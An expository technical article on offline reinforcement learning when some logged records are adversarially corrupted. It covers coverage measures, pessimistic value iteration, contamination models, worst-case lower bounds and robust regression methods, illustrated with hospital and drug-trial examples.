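# Offline Reinforcement Learning from Partly Corrupted Data: Guarantees and Experiments

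## Learning a policy from logged data when some records are false

In reinforcement learning, a machine learning algorithm learns a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation, to collect as much reward as possible over a sequence of decisions. In the usual online form, the algorithm tries actions and observes what follows. Offline reinforcement learning instead uses a fixed dataset of past decisions, with no further interaction with the environment. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) explains why offline methods are needed in clinical trials, online education and recommendation systems, where people are part of the environment. People are hard to simulate accurately, and an algorithm that experiments on real patients can harm them before it has learned much. Logs of ordinary practice already exist, and learning from them avoids this risk.

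Suppose a hospital keeps a log of 2,000 patients with a chronic illness, each seen at five visits. At every visit, a clinician notes whether the illness is mild or severe and prescribes drug A or drug B. The log then shows whether the patient improved and the patient's condition on returning. Suppose also that 300 of the 10,000 records, or 3%, are false and that nobody knows which. Tran, Nika and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, name logging errors, distribution shift and adversarial manipulation as causes of such corruption. How good a treatment policy anyone can learn from this log depends on how many records are false, where in the log they are, and whether someone chose them after seeing the rest of the log.

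### The decision process and the suboptimality gap

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which has states s, actions a, rewards r, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a). The probability of the next state s′ depends only on the current state and action. An episode lasts H steps, where H is called the horizon, and H = 5 in the hospital example. A record, or transition, is one logged tuple (s, a, r, s′), and a trajectory is the full sequence of records for one patient. N is the number of records and n is the number of trajectories, so N = nH when every trajectory is complete.

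Two functions measure how good a policy π is. The state value V_h^π(s) is the expected total reward from step h onward for a patient in state s under π. The action value Q_h^π(s, a) is the same quantity when the first action is a and π takes over afterwards. The Bellman equation connects them:

Q_h^π(s, a) = E[ r + V_{h+1}^π(s′) | s, a ], with V_{H+1}^π = 0.

The value of giving drug B to a severely ill patient today is today's expected benefit plus the expected value of the condition in which the patient returns. For the best policy, V_h(s) is the largest Q_h(s, a) over the available actions, so one can compute all values backward from the last visit. An offline algorithm has to estimate the expectations from the log, so an error at the fifth visit enters the estimates for the fourth and, through them, those for the third.

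The measure of success is the suboptimality gap, the expected return of a comparison policy minus that of the learned policy, both in the uncorrupted environment. Performing well only on the false records therefore does not reduce the gap. Some theorems use the optimal policy as the comparison. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) allows any comparison policy, which is useful when, for example, a hospital never tried the best treatment. Most papers assume that the expected reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so the gap can be as large as H, the number of steps in an episode.

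Real logs have far more states than "mild" and "severe", and most exact states occur once or never. Much of the theory therefore assumes a linear MDP. A known map φ turns every state-action pair into d numbers, its features, and both the expected reward and the transition probabilities are linear in them:

r(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀθ and P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀμ(s′), with θ and μ unknown.

Substituting these into the Bellman equation shows that, for any function V used as the value of the next state, the expectation of r + V(s′) equals φ(s, a)ᵀw for some vector w. Value estimation then becomes a linear regression of r + V(s′) on φ(s, a). The tabular case, in which every state-action pair gets its own estimate, is the special case d = SA for S states and A actions, where φ(s, a) has a one in the position of its own pair and zeros elsewhere. The hospital log has d = 4.

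### Why the data must cover something

If no severely ill patient ever received drug B, the log would be the same whether B cures such patients or kills them. No method can determine which is true from the log, however many records there are. Every guarantee in offline learning either assumes some form of coverage or has a bound that grows as coverage gets worse.

Jiang and Xie distinguish two kinds of data coverage. All-policy coverage requires the data to represent what every candidate policy would do, while single-policy coverage requires this for only one good policy. All-policy coverage can be impractical. If each sequence of H two-way choices leads to its own state, there are 2^H paths, more than a million for H = 20, and any dataset of reasonable size misses nearly all of them.

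Linear theory has a number for each. Let Σ_ν be the average of φφᵀ over the distribution ν from which the data come, and let Σ_π̃ be the same average over the pairs that a comparison policy π̃ visits, taken across all H steps. Uniform coverage ξ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_ν. It is positive when the data sample every feature direction. The relative condition number is

κ = the largest value, over all vectors w, of (wᵀΣ_π̃ w) / (wᵀΣ_ν w),

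or how much more the comparison policy uses any feature direction than the data do. In a tabular log both matrices are diagonal, with visiting frequencies on the diagonal. So ξ is simply the smallest share that any pair has in the data, and κ is the largest ratio of the policy's share to the data's share. Suppose the hospital's records fall as follows, and compare two policies: one that always prescribes A, and one that prescribes A to mild cases and B to severe ones.

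| Condition and drug | Records | Share in the data | Always A: share | Ratio | B if severe: share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, A | 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Mild, B | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Severe, A | 3,500 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |
| Severe, B | 500 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 5.00 |

In this example, ξ = 0.05. With four pairs, ξ can be at most 0.25, and in general it is at most 1/d when feature vectors have length at most one. The policy that always prescribes A has κ = 1.4, and the policy that gives B to severe cases has κ = 5. For either policy, κ can be at most 1/ξ = 20.

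The two measures behave differently when the log lacks a treatment for some group of patients. If the 1,000 mild patients on B had received A instead, ξ would drop to zero, while κ would be 1.17 for the first policy and still 5 for the second, because neither policy gives B to mild patients. If instead the log had no severe patients on B, κ would be infinite for the second policy and finite for the first. Jiang and Xie point out that, with linear features, κ can be finite even for a policy that uses state-action pairs absent from the data, provided the data cover the same feature directions. For example, a log with doses of 10 and 20 milligrams may cover a dose of 15 in this sense, if the linear model is right.

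### Pessimism on clean data

Single-policy coverage is enough only for an algorithm that lowers its value estimates for actions with few records. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, show what goes wrong without this adjustment, using a problem with one state and one step. In a numerical version of their example, outcomes carry noise with standard deviation 1. Drug A has a true mean benefit of 0.7 and 400 records, so its sample average is typically off by 0.05. Ten other drugs have no effect and one record each. The largest of those ten readings averages about 1.5 and beats drug A's average more than nine times in ten, so an algorithm that picks the highest average will usually pick a drug with no effect. More records for drug A would not help. Jin and colleagues call this problem spurious correlation, because the choice of action and the error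 in its estimate come from the same data.

Pessimism means choosing actions by a lower estimate of their value. If that estimate is two standard deviations below each average, drug A scores about 0.6, and a drug with one record would need a reading above 2.6 to beat it. Jiang and Xie give the general argument. Let R(a) be the true mean, R⁻(a) a valid lower limit, a* the best action and â the action with the highest lower limit. Then R(â) ≥ R⁻(â) ≥ R⁻(a*), so the loss R(a*) − R(â) is at most R(a*) − R⁻(a*). This bound depends only on the uncertainty about the best action, however uncertain the values of the other actions are.

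Pessimistic value iteration extends this to many steps. It starts from the estimate V̂_{H+1} = 0 and works backward from step H to step 1:

1. Regress r + V̂_{h+1}(s′) on φ(s, a), using the records of step h.
2. Subtract a bonus Γ_h(s, a) from the fitted value and clip the result to lie between 0 and H − h + 1. Call it Q̂_h(s, a).
3. In each state take the action with the largest Q̂_h, and use that largest value as V̂_h(s).

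(The word "bonus" is a leftover from online learning, where algorithms add the same quantity to encourage exploration.)

Suppose the bonus is at least as large as the regression error at every pair and every step. Let ι_h(s, a) be the true expectation of r + V̂_{h+1}(s′) minus Q̂_h(s, a). Because the algorithm has subtracted the bonus, ι_h is never negative, and it is never more than 2Γ_h. Jin and colleagues split the suboptimality gap into three parts: the expected sum of ι_h along the comparison policy's path, minus the expected sum of ι_h along the learned policy's path, plus an optimisation term. The optimisation term is never positive when the learned policy takes the highest-valued action. The part with the minus sign is the spurious correlation, and pessimism makes it harmless, since subtracting something non-negative can only lower the total. What remains is

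SubOpt ≤ 2 Σ_h E_π̃[ Γ_h(s_h, a_h) ],

twice the expected bonus along the comparison policy's path. Jin and colleagues prove this against the optimal policy, and Zhang and colleagues against any comparison policy.

For a linear MDP, the penalty that Jin and colleagues use is Γ_h(s, a) = β √(φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ), where Λ_h is the sum of φφᵀ over the records of step h plus the identity matrix. β is a constant times dH√log(2dHn/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. (They write K for n and ξ for δ.) In a tabular log, the penalty reduces to β/√(m + 1) for a pair with m records at that step. If the shares in the table hold at each of the hospital's visits, a mild patient on A has m = 1,000 and a severe patient on B has m = 100, so the penalty for the second pair is about three times as large. When the data cover the optimal policy well, the gap is of order d^{3/2}H²/√n up to logarithms, and it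 vanishes as the log grows. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) reports that this method's bound is larger than the best possible one by a factor of about √d·H.

The theorem needs no coverage assumption, though its bound is large when coverage is poor. It does need what Jin and colleagues call compliance, which means that, given the state and action, each logged reward and next state must be a draw from the true process. A false record violates this condition. The bonus doesn't protect against false records, because it depends only on which state-action pairs appear in the log and how often. Rewriting half the outcomes for a pair leaves its bonus unchanged but can shift its average by one half. Zhang and colleagues enlarge the bonus by an amount that depends on the fraction of records that are corrupted.

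### Four ways to corrupt a log

Statisticians had models of false data long before anyone applied them to reinforcement learning, and the models' names are now used inconsistently. In the model that Peter Huber introduced in 1964, each sample comes from the true distribution with probability 1 − ε and from another distribution that an adversary picks with probability ε. Faulty software that garbles each hospital record independently with probability 0.03 fits this model. The number of false records among N is random and equals εN only on average, as *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) points out. With 10,000 hospital records, it would usually be within about 35 of 300.

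The theory of corrupted offline learning mostly uses a harsher model than Huber's, called ε-contamination. As Zhang and colleagues define it, the adversary inspects the complete clean dataset and replaces up to a fraction ε of the records with anything it likes. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, call this the strong contamination model. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, explains that this adversary, unlike Huber's, sees the actual samples before acting and can remove honest points as well as add false ones. For example, it could read the hospital log and delete the recoveries on a rival's drug, which no mixture model describes. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) defines an intermediate model with an oblivious adversary, who must decide which samples to corrupt,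 and how, before seeing them.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call the replacement model Huber's, as does *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), which studies the same problem with two opposed players. It therefore helps to check how a paper in this field defines "Huber contamination". A guarantee that holds when an adversary inspects the data before replacing records is stronger than one that holds only under Huber's original model.

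Tran and colleagues let the adversary alter up to a fraction ε of whole trajectories rather than individual records, as when two patients' files are swapped. (The number of trajectories, n here, is N in their paper.) A fraction ε of whole trajectories contains the same fraction of the records, but the same number of false records can affect far more trajectories if they are scattered. For example, 300 false records, one per patient, affect 300 of the 2,000 trajectories, or 15%. In general, corrupting a fraction ε of the records can affect a fraction εH of the trajectories, where H is the number of records in each trajectory.

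Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, measure corruption by the size of the errors rather than the number of false records. Their adversary also acts at a different time, during data collection. After the data collector has chosen an action, the adversary alters the reward and the next state, and the trajectory continues from the altered state. For example, if a pharmacy hands out the wrong drug at a patient's second visit, the log shows the prescribed drug next to an outcome that it did not cause. The later visits are recorded accurately, but they follow a course the patient would not otherwise have taken.

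To measure corruption, let 𝒯g(s, a) be the true expectation of r + g(s′), where g is some next-step value function, and let 𝒯ᵢg(s, a) be the same expectation under the corrupted process behind trajectory i. Their difference at a logged pair is the error that corruption adds to that record's learning target. Cumulative corruption ζ is the sum of the absolute differences over all trajectories and steps. Ye and colleagues scale rewards so that an episode earns at most 1, and g takes values between 0 and 1.

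### Converting ε to ζ

On that scale, Ye and colleagues relate the two measures by ε = ζ/(nH). If the true and corrupted targets both lie between 0 and 1, each false record adds at most 1 to ζ, so εnH false records add at most εnH. The hospital's 300 false records add at most 300, and 300/10,000 gives ε = 0.03. If rewards can be as large as 1 at every step, targets can be as large as H, and the same records could produce a ζ of up to εnH². Anyone comparing bounds from different papers therefore has to divide by H first.

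The conversion is valid as an upper bound when errors are bounded, but it fails as an equation in several situations. If a badly calibrated instrument shifts every target by 0.03, ζ is again 300, but all 10,000 records are false and ε = 1, so a guarantee that assumes 3% false records does not apply. If 300 records are each wrong by 0.01, ζ is 3, a hundredth of what the formula suggests, and a bound in terms of ζ gives a much stronger guarantee for this log than a bound in terms of ε. The formula also fails when individual errors are very large. Zhang and colleagues let the adversary write any real number as a reward, so one entry of 1,000 gives ε = 1/10,000 and a ζ of about 1,000.

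Ye and colleagues' model also differs in kind from Zhang and colleagues' in two ways. First, the adversary can falsify only what follows the logged state and action, so ζ has no term for a record filed under the wrong drug. Second, ζ doesn't count the later effects of a corruption. Every record after the pharmacy patient's second visit may differ from what it would have been without the mistake, but only the second visit adds to ζ, because everything after it follows the true process. Ye and colleagues distinguish their setting from Zhang and colleagues' for this reason.

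### What robust statistics can and cannot repair

The methods for handling false records come from robust statistics, which builds on a basic fact: one false value can move a mean by any amount, but it can move the median no further than a neighbouring correct value. Suppose nine patients score 46, 47, 48, 49, 50, 51, 52, 53 and 54, so that the mean and the median are both 50. If a typing error turns the 46 into 5,200, the mean rises to about 623 and the median to 51. A larger error would raise the mean further but leave the median at 51.

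Kamath bounds the error of the median as an estimate of the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, when an adversary has replaced a fraction ε of the N samples and ε is below one third. With high probability, the median is within a constant times (1/√N + ε) of the true mean. The 1/√N term is ordinary sampling error and shrinks with more data, but the ε term does not. Diakonikolas and Kane explain why no estimator can remove the ε term, even in Huber's milder model. If two normal distributions have means that differ by a small amount of order ε, an adversary can choose a noise distribution for each so that the two mixtures are identical. The two cases are then indistinguishable even with infinite data, so any estimate must be wrong by about ε in at least one of them.

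When a fraction ε of d-dimensional data is corrupted, taking the median of each coordinate separately can leave an error of order ε√d, according to Diakonikolas and Kane. Estimators that avoid this growth with dimension, such as Tukey's median, were long known but intractable to compute. According to Kamath, researchers solved this problem in 2016 with a polynomial-time estimator whose error from contamination is of order ε√log(1/ε), whatever the dimension. Similar ideas produced robust methods for linear regression. Theorists of offline learning usually treat such a method as a ready-made component, called a robust regression oracle, and assume that its error is bounded when a fraction ε of its data is corrupted.

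Yes-or-no outcomes such as the hospital's are safer up to a point, because flipping 300 of 10,000 moves the overall average by at most 0.03. But an adversary who flips 300 outcomes among the 500 severe patients on drug B can move that pair's average by 0.6, which is ε/ξ. Taking the median doesn't help, because the median of yes-or-no outcomes is itself a yes or a no, and with 60% of the pair's records false, the true records are no longer a majority. The lower bounds for offline learning start from cases like this, where the false records are concentrated on one pair.

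The damage also depends on which part of a record is false. In the regression for values, the response is r + V̂(s′) and the covariate is φ(s, a), so a wrong reward or next state produces a false response, and a wrong state or action produces a false covariate. False covariates can do more damage, even when every number in the record looks ordinary. For example, fitting a line y = wx to 100 correct records with x = 0.1 and y = 0.1 gives w = 1. Adding one record with x = 0.1 and a false response of 0 lowers w to 0.99. If that record also has a false covariate of x = 1, w falls to 0.5. None of the correct records has a large x, so this one record carries as much weight in the fit as all the others together.

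Nika and colleagues use a regression method called SCRAM when only responses are false, because it does not need strong coverage. When covariates may be false too, they use robust least squares, which requires strong coverage. The Huber loss, which some deep methods use, is aimed at false responses. It is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so an extreme response affects the fit less.

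False covariates also distort measured coverage. An adversary who replaces 300 of the 500 records of severe patients on B with records of mild patients on A cuts the measured ξ from 0.05 to 0.02. Nika and colleagues therefore prove separate results for coverage that holds in the corrupted data and for coverage that holds only in the clean data. False records can also make coverage look better than it is. If no severe patient had received drug B, 300 invented records of severe patients on B would make κ finite for a policy that prescribes it to them, even though all the evidence about that treatment would be false.

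## Proofs of what no method can achieve

A lower bound is a proof that every method performs badly on at least one problem. For corrupted data, the proof usually involves two environments with different best policies and an adversary who can make them produce the same log. A method's only input is the log, however much computing power it uses, so it returns the same policy in both environments, and that policy is poor in one of them.

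Zhang and colleagues prove two limits on what any method can achieve. The first holds even for methods that are given the corrupted fraction ε. The second applies when some actions are rare in the data and ε is unknown.

### Spending the whole budget on the rarest pair

In a linear MDP with d features and horizon H, an adversary who replaces a fraction ε of the records can force a suboptimality gap of order dHε on any method. The proof uses the tabular case, where d = SA, the number of state-action pairs. At least one pair must hold at most 1/(SA) of the data, so an adversary who targets only that pair can replace at least a fraction SAε of its records. With 20 pairs and ε = 0.01, the rarest pair holds at most 5% of the data, and an adversary who replaces 1% of all records can falsify at least 20% of that pair's records.

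Suppose a clinic treats one condition with 20 drugs and has 10,000 records, 500 for each drug. The adversary may alter 100 of them. A standard drug cures 10% of patients, 18 others cure nobody, and a new drug cures either 20% or nobody. If the new drug cures 20%, about 100 of its 500 patients recovered, and the adversary rewrites those recoveries as failures. The log then looks the same as if the new drug cured nobody. Recommending the standard drug loses 0.1 per visit if the new drug works, and recommending the new drug loses 0.1 if it doesn't. Tossing a coin between them loses 0.05 on average in either case, and no other mixture has a smaller worst-case loss. In general, the standard drug succeeds with probability SAε/2 and the new one with probability 0 or SAε, so the unavoidable loss is SAε/4 per step.

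The number of recoveries varies by chance, and the adversary fails if the new drug had more than 100 recoveries. Zhang and colleagues show that the budget is sufficient with probability at least 1/4, because the pair has no more records than expected at least half the time, and in at least half of those cases its positive rewards stay within the budget. The adversary can succeed much more often by settling for a slightly smaller loss. If the new drug cured 18% instead of 20%, a log of a million records would contain about 9,000 recoveries to erase, and the adversary could alter 10,000 records, so its budget would almost always be sufficient.

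The factor H appears because the same loss can recur at every step. In the clinic, if a patient's condition never changes, the same choice comes up at each of H visits. For problems with many states, Zhang and colleagues arrange the states in a tree. Some actions lead from a state to one of its children, others leave the state unchanged, and a policy that reaches a leaf stays there. The tree is shallow enough that a policy can reach any state and still repeat a rewarding action for about half the episode.

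The proof as written uses the rarest state-action pair in the data, but that pair's action could lead down the tree and so give its reward only once. At least half of all pairs leave the state unchanged, so the rarest of these makes up at most 2/(SA) of the data. Using that pair instead fixes the proof and changes the bound only by a constant factor.

### Why dimension matters and more data do not help

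Robust estimates of a mean can have an error that hardly depends on dimension when each record carries information about every coordinate. If a clinic takes 20 measurements of every patient, 1% of false records is 1% of the evidence for each of the 20 averages. The factor d arises in the drug log because each record carries information about only one drug. The method has to solve 20 separate estimation problems with one shared dataset, and the adversary can put all the false records into one of them. Zhang and colleagues call this a multi-task learning effect. When d reaches 1/ε, the adversary can falsify every record of the rarest pair. With 100 drugs and ε = 0.01, for example, some drug has at most 100 records, and all of them may be false.

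The theorem holds for every data distribution, including one the method's designer chose in advance, so collecting the data more carefully doesn't remove the problem. Sampling all state-action pairs equally is the best defence in the tabular case, and any other distribution leaves some pair with a share of the data below 1/(SA).

The adversary in this proof alters only rewards, so a method that checks states, actions and next states for errors finds none. The altered rewards are 0, the most common reward in the log, so they are not outliers either. Zhang and colleagues note that the adversary can plan its changes without reading the log if it knows the distribution of the data.

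A larger log does not reduce the loss if the corrupted fraction stays the same. If the clinic collects 100,000 records, 5,000 of them are for the new drug, and the adversary can alter 1,000 of those, again 20%. The loss would shrink only if the number of false records stayed fixed. With 100 false records among 100,000, ε falls to 0.001, and the adversary can alter only 2% of the new drug's records.

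### When nobody knows how much is false

The clinic example applies even to a method that knows ε. Not knowing ε makes the problem harder when the data need not contain a minimum share of each action. Consider a method whose suboptimality gap shrinks to zero on clean data as the log grows, for any comparison policy with finite κ. Zhang and colleagues prove that for every ε up to 1/2, there is a problem on which an adversary who can alter a fraction ε of the records can give this method a gap of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/4.

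Their example is a two-armed bandit, a problem with one state, one step and two actions called arms. Let arm 1 have a share p = 0.05 of the data, and let ε = 0.05 as well. In a log of 10,000 records, arm 1 has about 500, and every one of them shows a reward of 1. Arm 2 has about 9,500, and half of them show a reward of 1. Two explanations fit this log equally well:

| | All records are true | All arm 1 records are false |
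|---|---|---|
| True mean reward of arm 1 | 1 | 0 |
| True mean reward of arm 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Records altered | 0 | 500 |
| Best arm | Arm 1 | Arm 2 |
| κ of the best arm | 20 | 1.05 |
| Loss from choosing arm 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Loss from choosing arm 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the log is clean, arm 1 is the better arm and has a finite κ, so a method that converges on clean data must choose it once the log is large enough. The method therefore also chooses arm 1 when the adversary has changed all of that arm's rewards from 0 to 1, and it loses 0.5. The adversary can do this whenever arm 1 has at most 500 records, which happens about half the time. If arm 1's share were 4%, the budget would nearly always be enough.

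This result holds even if we know that any attack altered 5% of the records, but not whether an attack took place. Nika and colleagues extend both this result and the lower bound for known ε to two-player games.

Suppose instead that the method is given an upper bound of 5% on the fraction of false records and is allowed to perform poorly on clean data. Under this bound, arm 1's true mean may be as low as 0, while arm 2's cannot be much below 0.45. A pessimistic method therefore chooses arm 2, which is right if the adversary acted but loses 0.5 if every record is true. The value of ε isn't enough to determine whether the adversary acted, but it allows a weaker guarantee that the method will do nearly as well as any policy for which κε is small. Here κε is 1 for arm 1 and about 0.05 for arm 2, so the guarantee covers only arm 2.

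The argument depends on arm 1 being rare. If p is arm 1's share of the log, altering a fraction ε of the log can shift that arm's average by ε/p, and the method's loss is ε/(2p). With p = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, the loss is only 0.05. Both arms appear in the log, so "without full coverage" here means that the smallest share has no fixed lower limit. When such a limit exists, Zhang and colleagues' method can succeed without being given ε.

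### Why a learner that can experiment escapes

An online learner can try both arms equally often. Suppose it runs 1,000 trials, 500 with each arm, and an adversary falsifies 5% of the results, all of them for arm 1. These 50 false results are a tenth of arm 1's trials, so the arm's average is at least 0.9 if it always pays and at most 0.1 if it never does. The learner can tell the two cases apart without knowing ε. An offline method cannot choose how often each arm is tried. Whoever collected the log has already fixed arm 1's share at 5%, so the adversary can falsify all of that arm's results.

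Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier result that, in the online setting, the natural policy gradient algorithm reaches a gap of order √(κε) without knowing ε if it has an exploration policy with finite κ. Without such a policy, the best method they knew of tolerated only a corrupted fraction of order 1/√T over T episodes. Being able to experiment therefore removes this obstacle, but corruption can still do harm.

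Lower bounds for online learning can also grow with the dimension d. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) studies an adversary who alters transition probabilities by a total amount C. It proves that, with enough episodes, there is a problem on which any online algorithm loses at least (H − 2)(d − 1)C/64 in expected reward while learning, even if the algorithm knows C. In 2021, dimension had seemed to separate the two settings, because the best lower bound then known for online learning was of order Hε, with no factor d.

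A simpler case shows how the harm from corruption can grow with dimension. Suppose only one of d slot machines pays out, and an adversary suppresses its first C payouts. A player who doesn't know which machine is good has to try each one about C times, which wastes about dC plays, although the adversary interfered only C times. Online learners can correct uneven data by trying neglected options more often, but they cannot give each of d options more than 1/d of the trials.

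### The same limit in terms of cumulative corruption

Ye and colleagues prove a lower bound of order dζ/n, where ζ is the cumulative corruption and n the number of trajectories. It holds even if the method is given ζ and the data cover every feature direction as evenly as possible. When coverage is less even, the inverse of a coverage constant replaces d. In the linear case, this constant plays the role of ξ. The proof adapts Zhang and colleagues' construction, keeping the tree of states, the two environments that differ in the reward of one rarely visited state-action pair, and the adversary that erases that pair's rewards.

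Ye and colleagues cap the total reward of an episode at 1, so each reward in their construction is worth 1/H. The table compares the two bounds for d = 20, H = 5, n = 2,000 and ε = 0.01, leaving out constant factors. With these values, the adversary erases 100 rewards among 10,000 records.

| | Episode earns at most 1 | Each step earns at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each erased reward | 0.2 | 1 |
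| Cumulative corruption ζ | 20 | 100 |
| Lower bound dζ/n | 0.2 | 1 |
| Same bound in terms of ε | dε = 0.2 | dHε = 1 |

On the per-step scale, the bound agrees with Zhang and colleagues' dHε. The correct relation for this construction is ζ = εn. The general conversion ε = ζ/(nH) would make Ye and colleagues' bound five times too large here, because each erased reward shifts its learning target by only 1/H, which is less than the largest possible amount.

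*Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* proves an offline lower bound for altered transition probabilities rather than altered rewards. When the data cover every direction evenly in a linear model, this bound is of order dC/n, the same form as Ye and colleagues' bound.

### What a worst case implies for an ordinary log

These theorems prove that no method can guarantee a smaller loss for every problem and every pattern of corruption. They don't imply that a typical log with 1% false records leads to a loss this large. That happens only if the false records are concentrated on one pair that matters for choosing the best policy.

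Independent random errors are very unlikely to be so concentrated. If faulty software garbled each of the clinic's records with probability 0.01, about 5 of the new drug's 500 records would be false, and the drug's recorded recovery rate would barely change. The chance of garbling 100 of them is negligible. But ordinary mistakes can also be concentrated. For example, only one ward may use a certain drug, and it may enter all of that drug's outcomes under the wrong code. It is therefore worth comparing the suspected number of false records with the number of records for each important action, not only with the size of the whole log.

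The proofs also assume that the method has no information besides the log. In the bandit example, arm 1's records are either all true or all false, so checking one record against a reliable source would show which. Background knowledge can also help. For example, a doctor would doubt a drug that appeared to cure all 500 patients who took it.

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns its own features, so there may be no known d to put into the formula. The idea that rare actions are easy to corrupt still applies, but dHε gives no numerical prediction.

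### The open gap under partial coverage

When the data cover only a good comparison policy, the known upper and lower bounds do not match. If we ignore dimension and horizon, Zhang and colleagues' upper bound is of order √(κε), while their bandit implies a lower bound of order κε, even for a method that knows ε. Suppose a share p of the data comes from arm 1, where p is larger than ε but at most one half. Arm 1's true mean is either ε/(2p) above or ε/(2p) below arm 2's, and the adversary can make the two cases look alike. Whichever arm the method chooses, it loses ε/(2p) in one case. The better arm's κ is at most 1/p in both cases, so this loss is at least κε/2.

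For κ = 20 and ε = 0.01, κε is 0.2 and √(κε) is about 0.45. For ε = 0.0001, the values are 0.002 and about 0.045, so the uncertainty about the true limit grows from a factor of about 2 to about 22. Zhang and colleagues list this gap as an open problem and think closing it will probably require a tighter bonus. Tran and colleagues study problems where only s of the d features matter, and their best upper bound under partial coverage, of order √(κsε), also scales with the square root of ε. Nobody appears to have published a lower bound of order √ε for partial coverage with well-behaved rewards.

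*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) proves that an error of order √ε is unavoidable in a related problem, where rewards have finite variance but may occasionally be very large. At each step, an adversary can set the reward with probability ε. This probability is the same for every state and action, so the adversary cannot concentrate its corruption on a rare pair. Even so, any estimate of the optimal action values can have an error of this order, and the proof needs only one state and one action.

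An example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose 1% of the logged rewards are 10 and the rest are 0. The true reward may be 10 once in a hundred draws, which gives a mean of 0.1 and a variance of about 1. Or it may always be 0, and an adversary inserted every 10. The two means differ by 0.1, which is √ε for ε = 0.01. If a second action always gave a reward of 0.05, the learner could not tell which action was better, and either choice could fall 0.05 short of the best.

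This does not settle the question for partial coverage, because Zhang and colleagues assume that reward noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, which rules out rare rewards that grow this large as ε shrinks. Under that assumption, the √ε in their upper bound may be unavoidable, or it may come only from the current method and its analysis.

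## Guarantees when the data cover every direction

The adversary in the lower bounds succeeds by concentrating false records on a rare part of the log. If no feature direction is rare, so that the uniform coverage ξ is well above the corrupted fraction ε, a simple algorithm that Zhang and colleagues call robust least-squares value iteration (R-LSVI) comes fairly close to the best possible guarantee. It works like pessimistic value iteration, but it uses robust regression instead of least squares and sets the bonus to zero when coverage is full.

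### The algorithm

R-LSVI splits the N records at random into H parts of N/H records, one for each step of the episode. It then works backward from step H to step 1. At step h, it runs the robust regression on part h alone, with φ(s, a) as the covariate and r + V̂_{h+1}(s′) as the response. The fitted coefficients ŵ_h give the estimate Q̂_h(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀŵ_h, which the algorithm clips and maximises over actions, as pessimistic value iteration does.

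The split does not depend on which visit a record comes from. This is valid because rewards and transitions follow the same rule at every step in Zhang and colleagues' model, so a record from a first visit is also evidence about a fifth visit. In the hospital log, each part has 2,000 records, of which about 60, and rarely more than 75, are false. If the log were split by visit, an adversary could put all 300 false records into one part and corrupt 15% of it.

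Splitting also simplifies the proof. On clean data, V̂_{h+1} depends only on records outside part h, so standard regression theory applies to part h. Reusing the whole log at every step would require a proof that covers every value function the algorithm might produce, which typically adds a factor of √d. Zhang and colleagues say that practical implementations need not split the data. Their proof has a small gap, because an adversary who reads the whole log can choose the false records in one part to depend on the true records in another. A proof covering all value functions should close the gap, though the bound would grow faster with d.

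### What the regression method must achieve

Suppose the robust regression oracle receives m records, a fraction ε of them false. In the clean data, y = xᵀw* plus noise with standard deviation γ, and covariates have length at most one. Zhang and colleagues assume two guarantees, given here without constants and logarithms:

- Parameter guarantee, when coverage is at least ξ: ‖ŵ − w*‖ ≤ γ√(poly(d)/m)/ξ + γε/ξ.
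- Prediction guarantee, whatever the coverage: E_ν[(xᵀ(ŵ − w*))²] ≤ γ²poly(d)/m + γ²ε.

Here poly(d) is an unspecified polynomial in d. The parameter guarantee limits the prediction error at every state-action pair, whereas the prediction guarantee limits only the average squared error over the data and so allows large errors at rare pairs. Under coverage ξ, the prediction guarantee implies a parameter error of about γ√(ε/ξ) from corruption. For ξ = 0.05 and ε = 0.001, that is 0.14γ, compared with 0.02γ from the parameter guarantee.

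### Regression methods that exist

Pensia, Jog and Loh (2020), in *Robust regression with covariate filtering*, combine two older tools, covariate filtering and Huber regression. Their method first pairs up the records and takes differences, which makes the noise symmetric. It then filters the covariates in rounds. Each round finds the direction in which the remaining covariates vary most and removes records at random, with those far out in that direction more likely to be removed. The filter stops when the covariance is close to the identity matrix, and the method then minimises the Huber loss on the remaining records. The paper uses p for d and n for the number of records.

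The Huber loss limits the effect of a false response, but a single record whose covariate is also false can still move the fit by any amount. The filter removes covariates that are extreme enough to do this. After filtering, any fraction ε of the records contributes only about ε^{1−2/k} to the variance in any direction, where k describes how light the covariates' tails are. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total effect of the false records on the fit is then at most about √ε · √(ε^{1−2/k}) = ε^{1−1/k}.

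This error bound depends on several assumptions about the clean data:

- The covariates have mean zero and a known covariance, which one can rescale to the identity.
- They are hypercontractive, which means that in every direction the k-th root of the k-th moment is at most a constant times the standard deviation, for some k ≥ 4.
- The noise is independent of the covariates.

The error falls to about ε√log(1/ε) for Gaussian covariates, but rises to √ε if the covariance is unknown. The method needs on the order of d log d records and runs in polynomial time because the filter is efficient and the Huber loss is convex.

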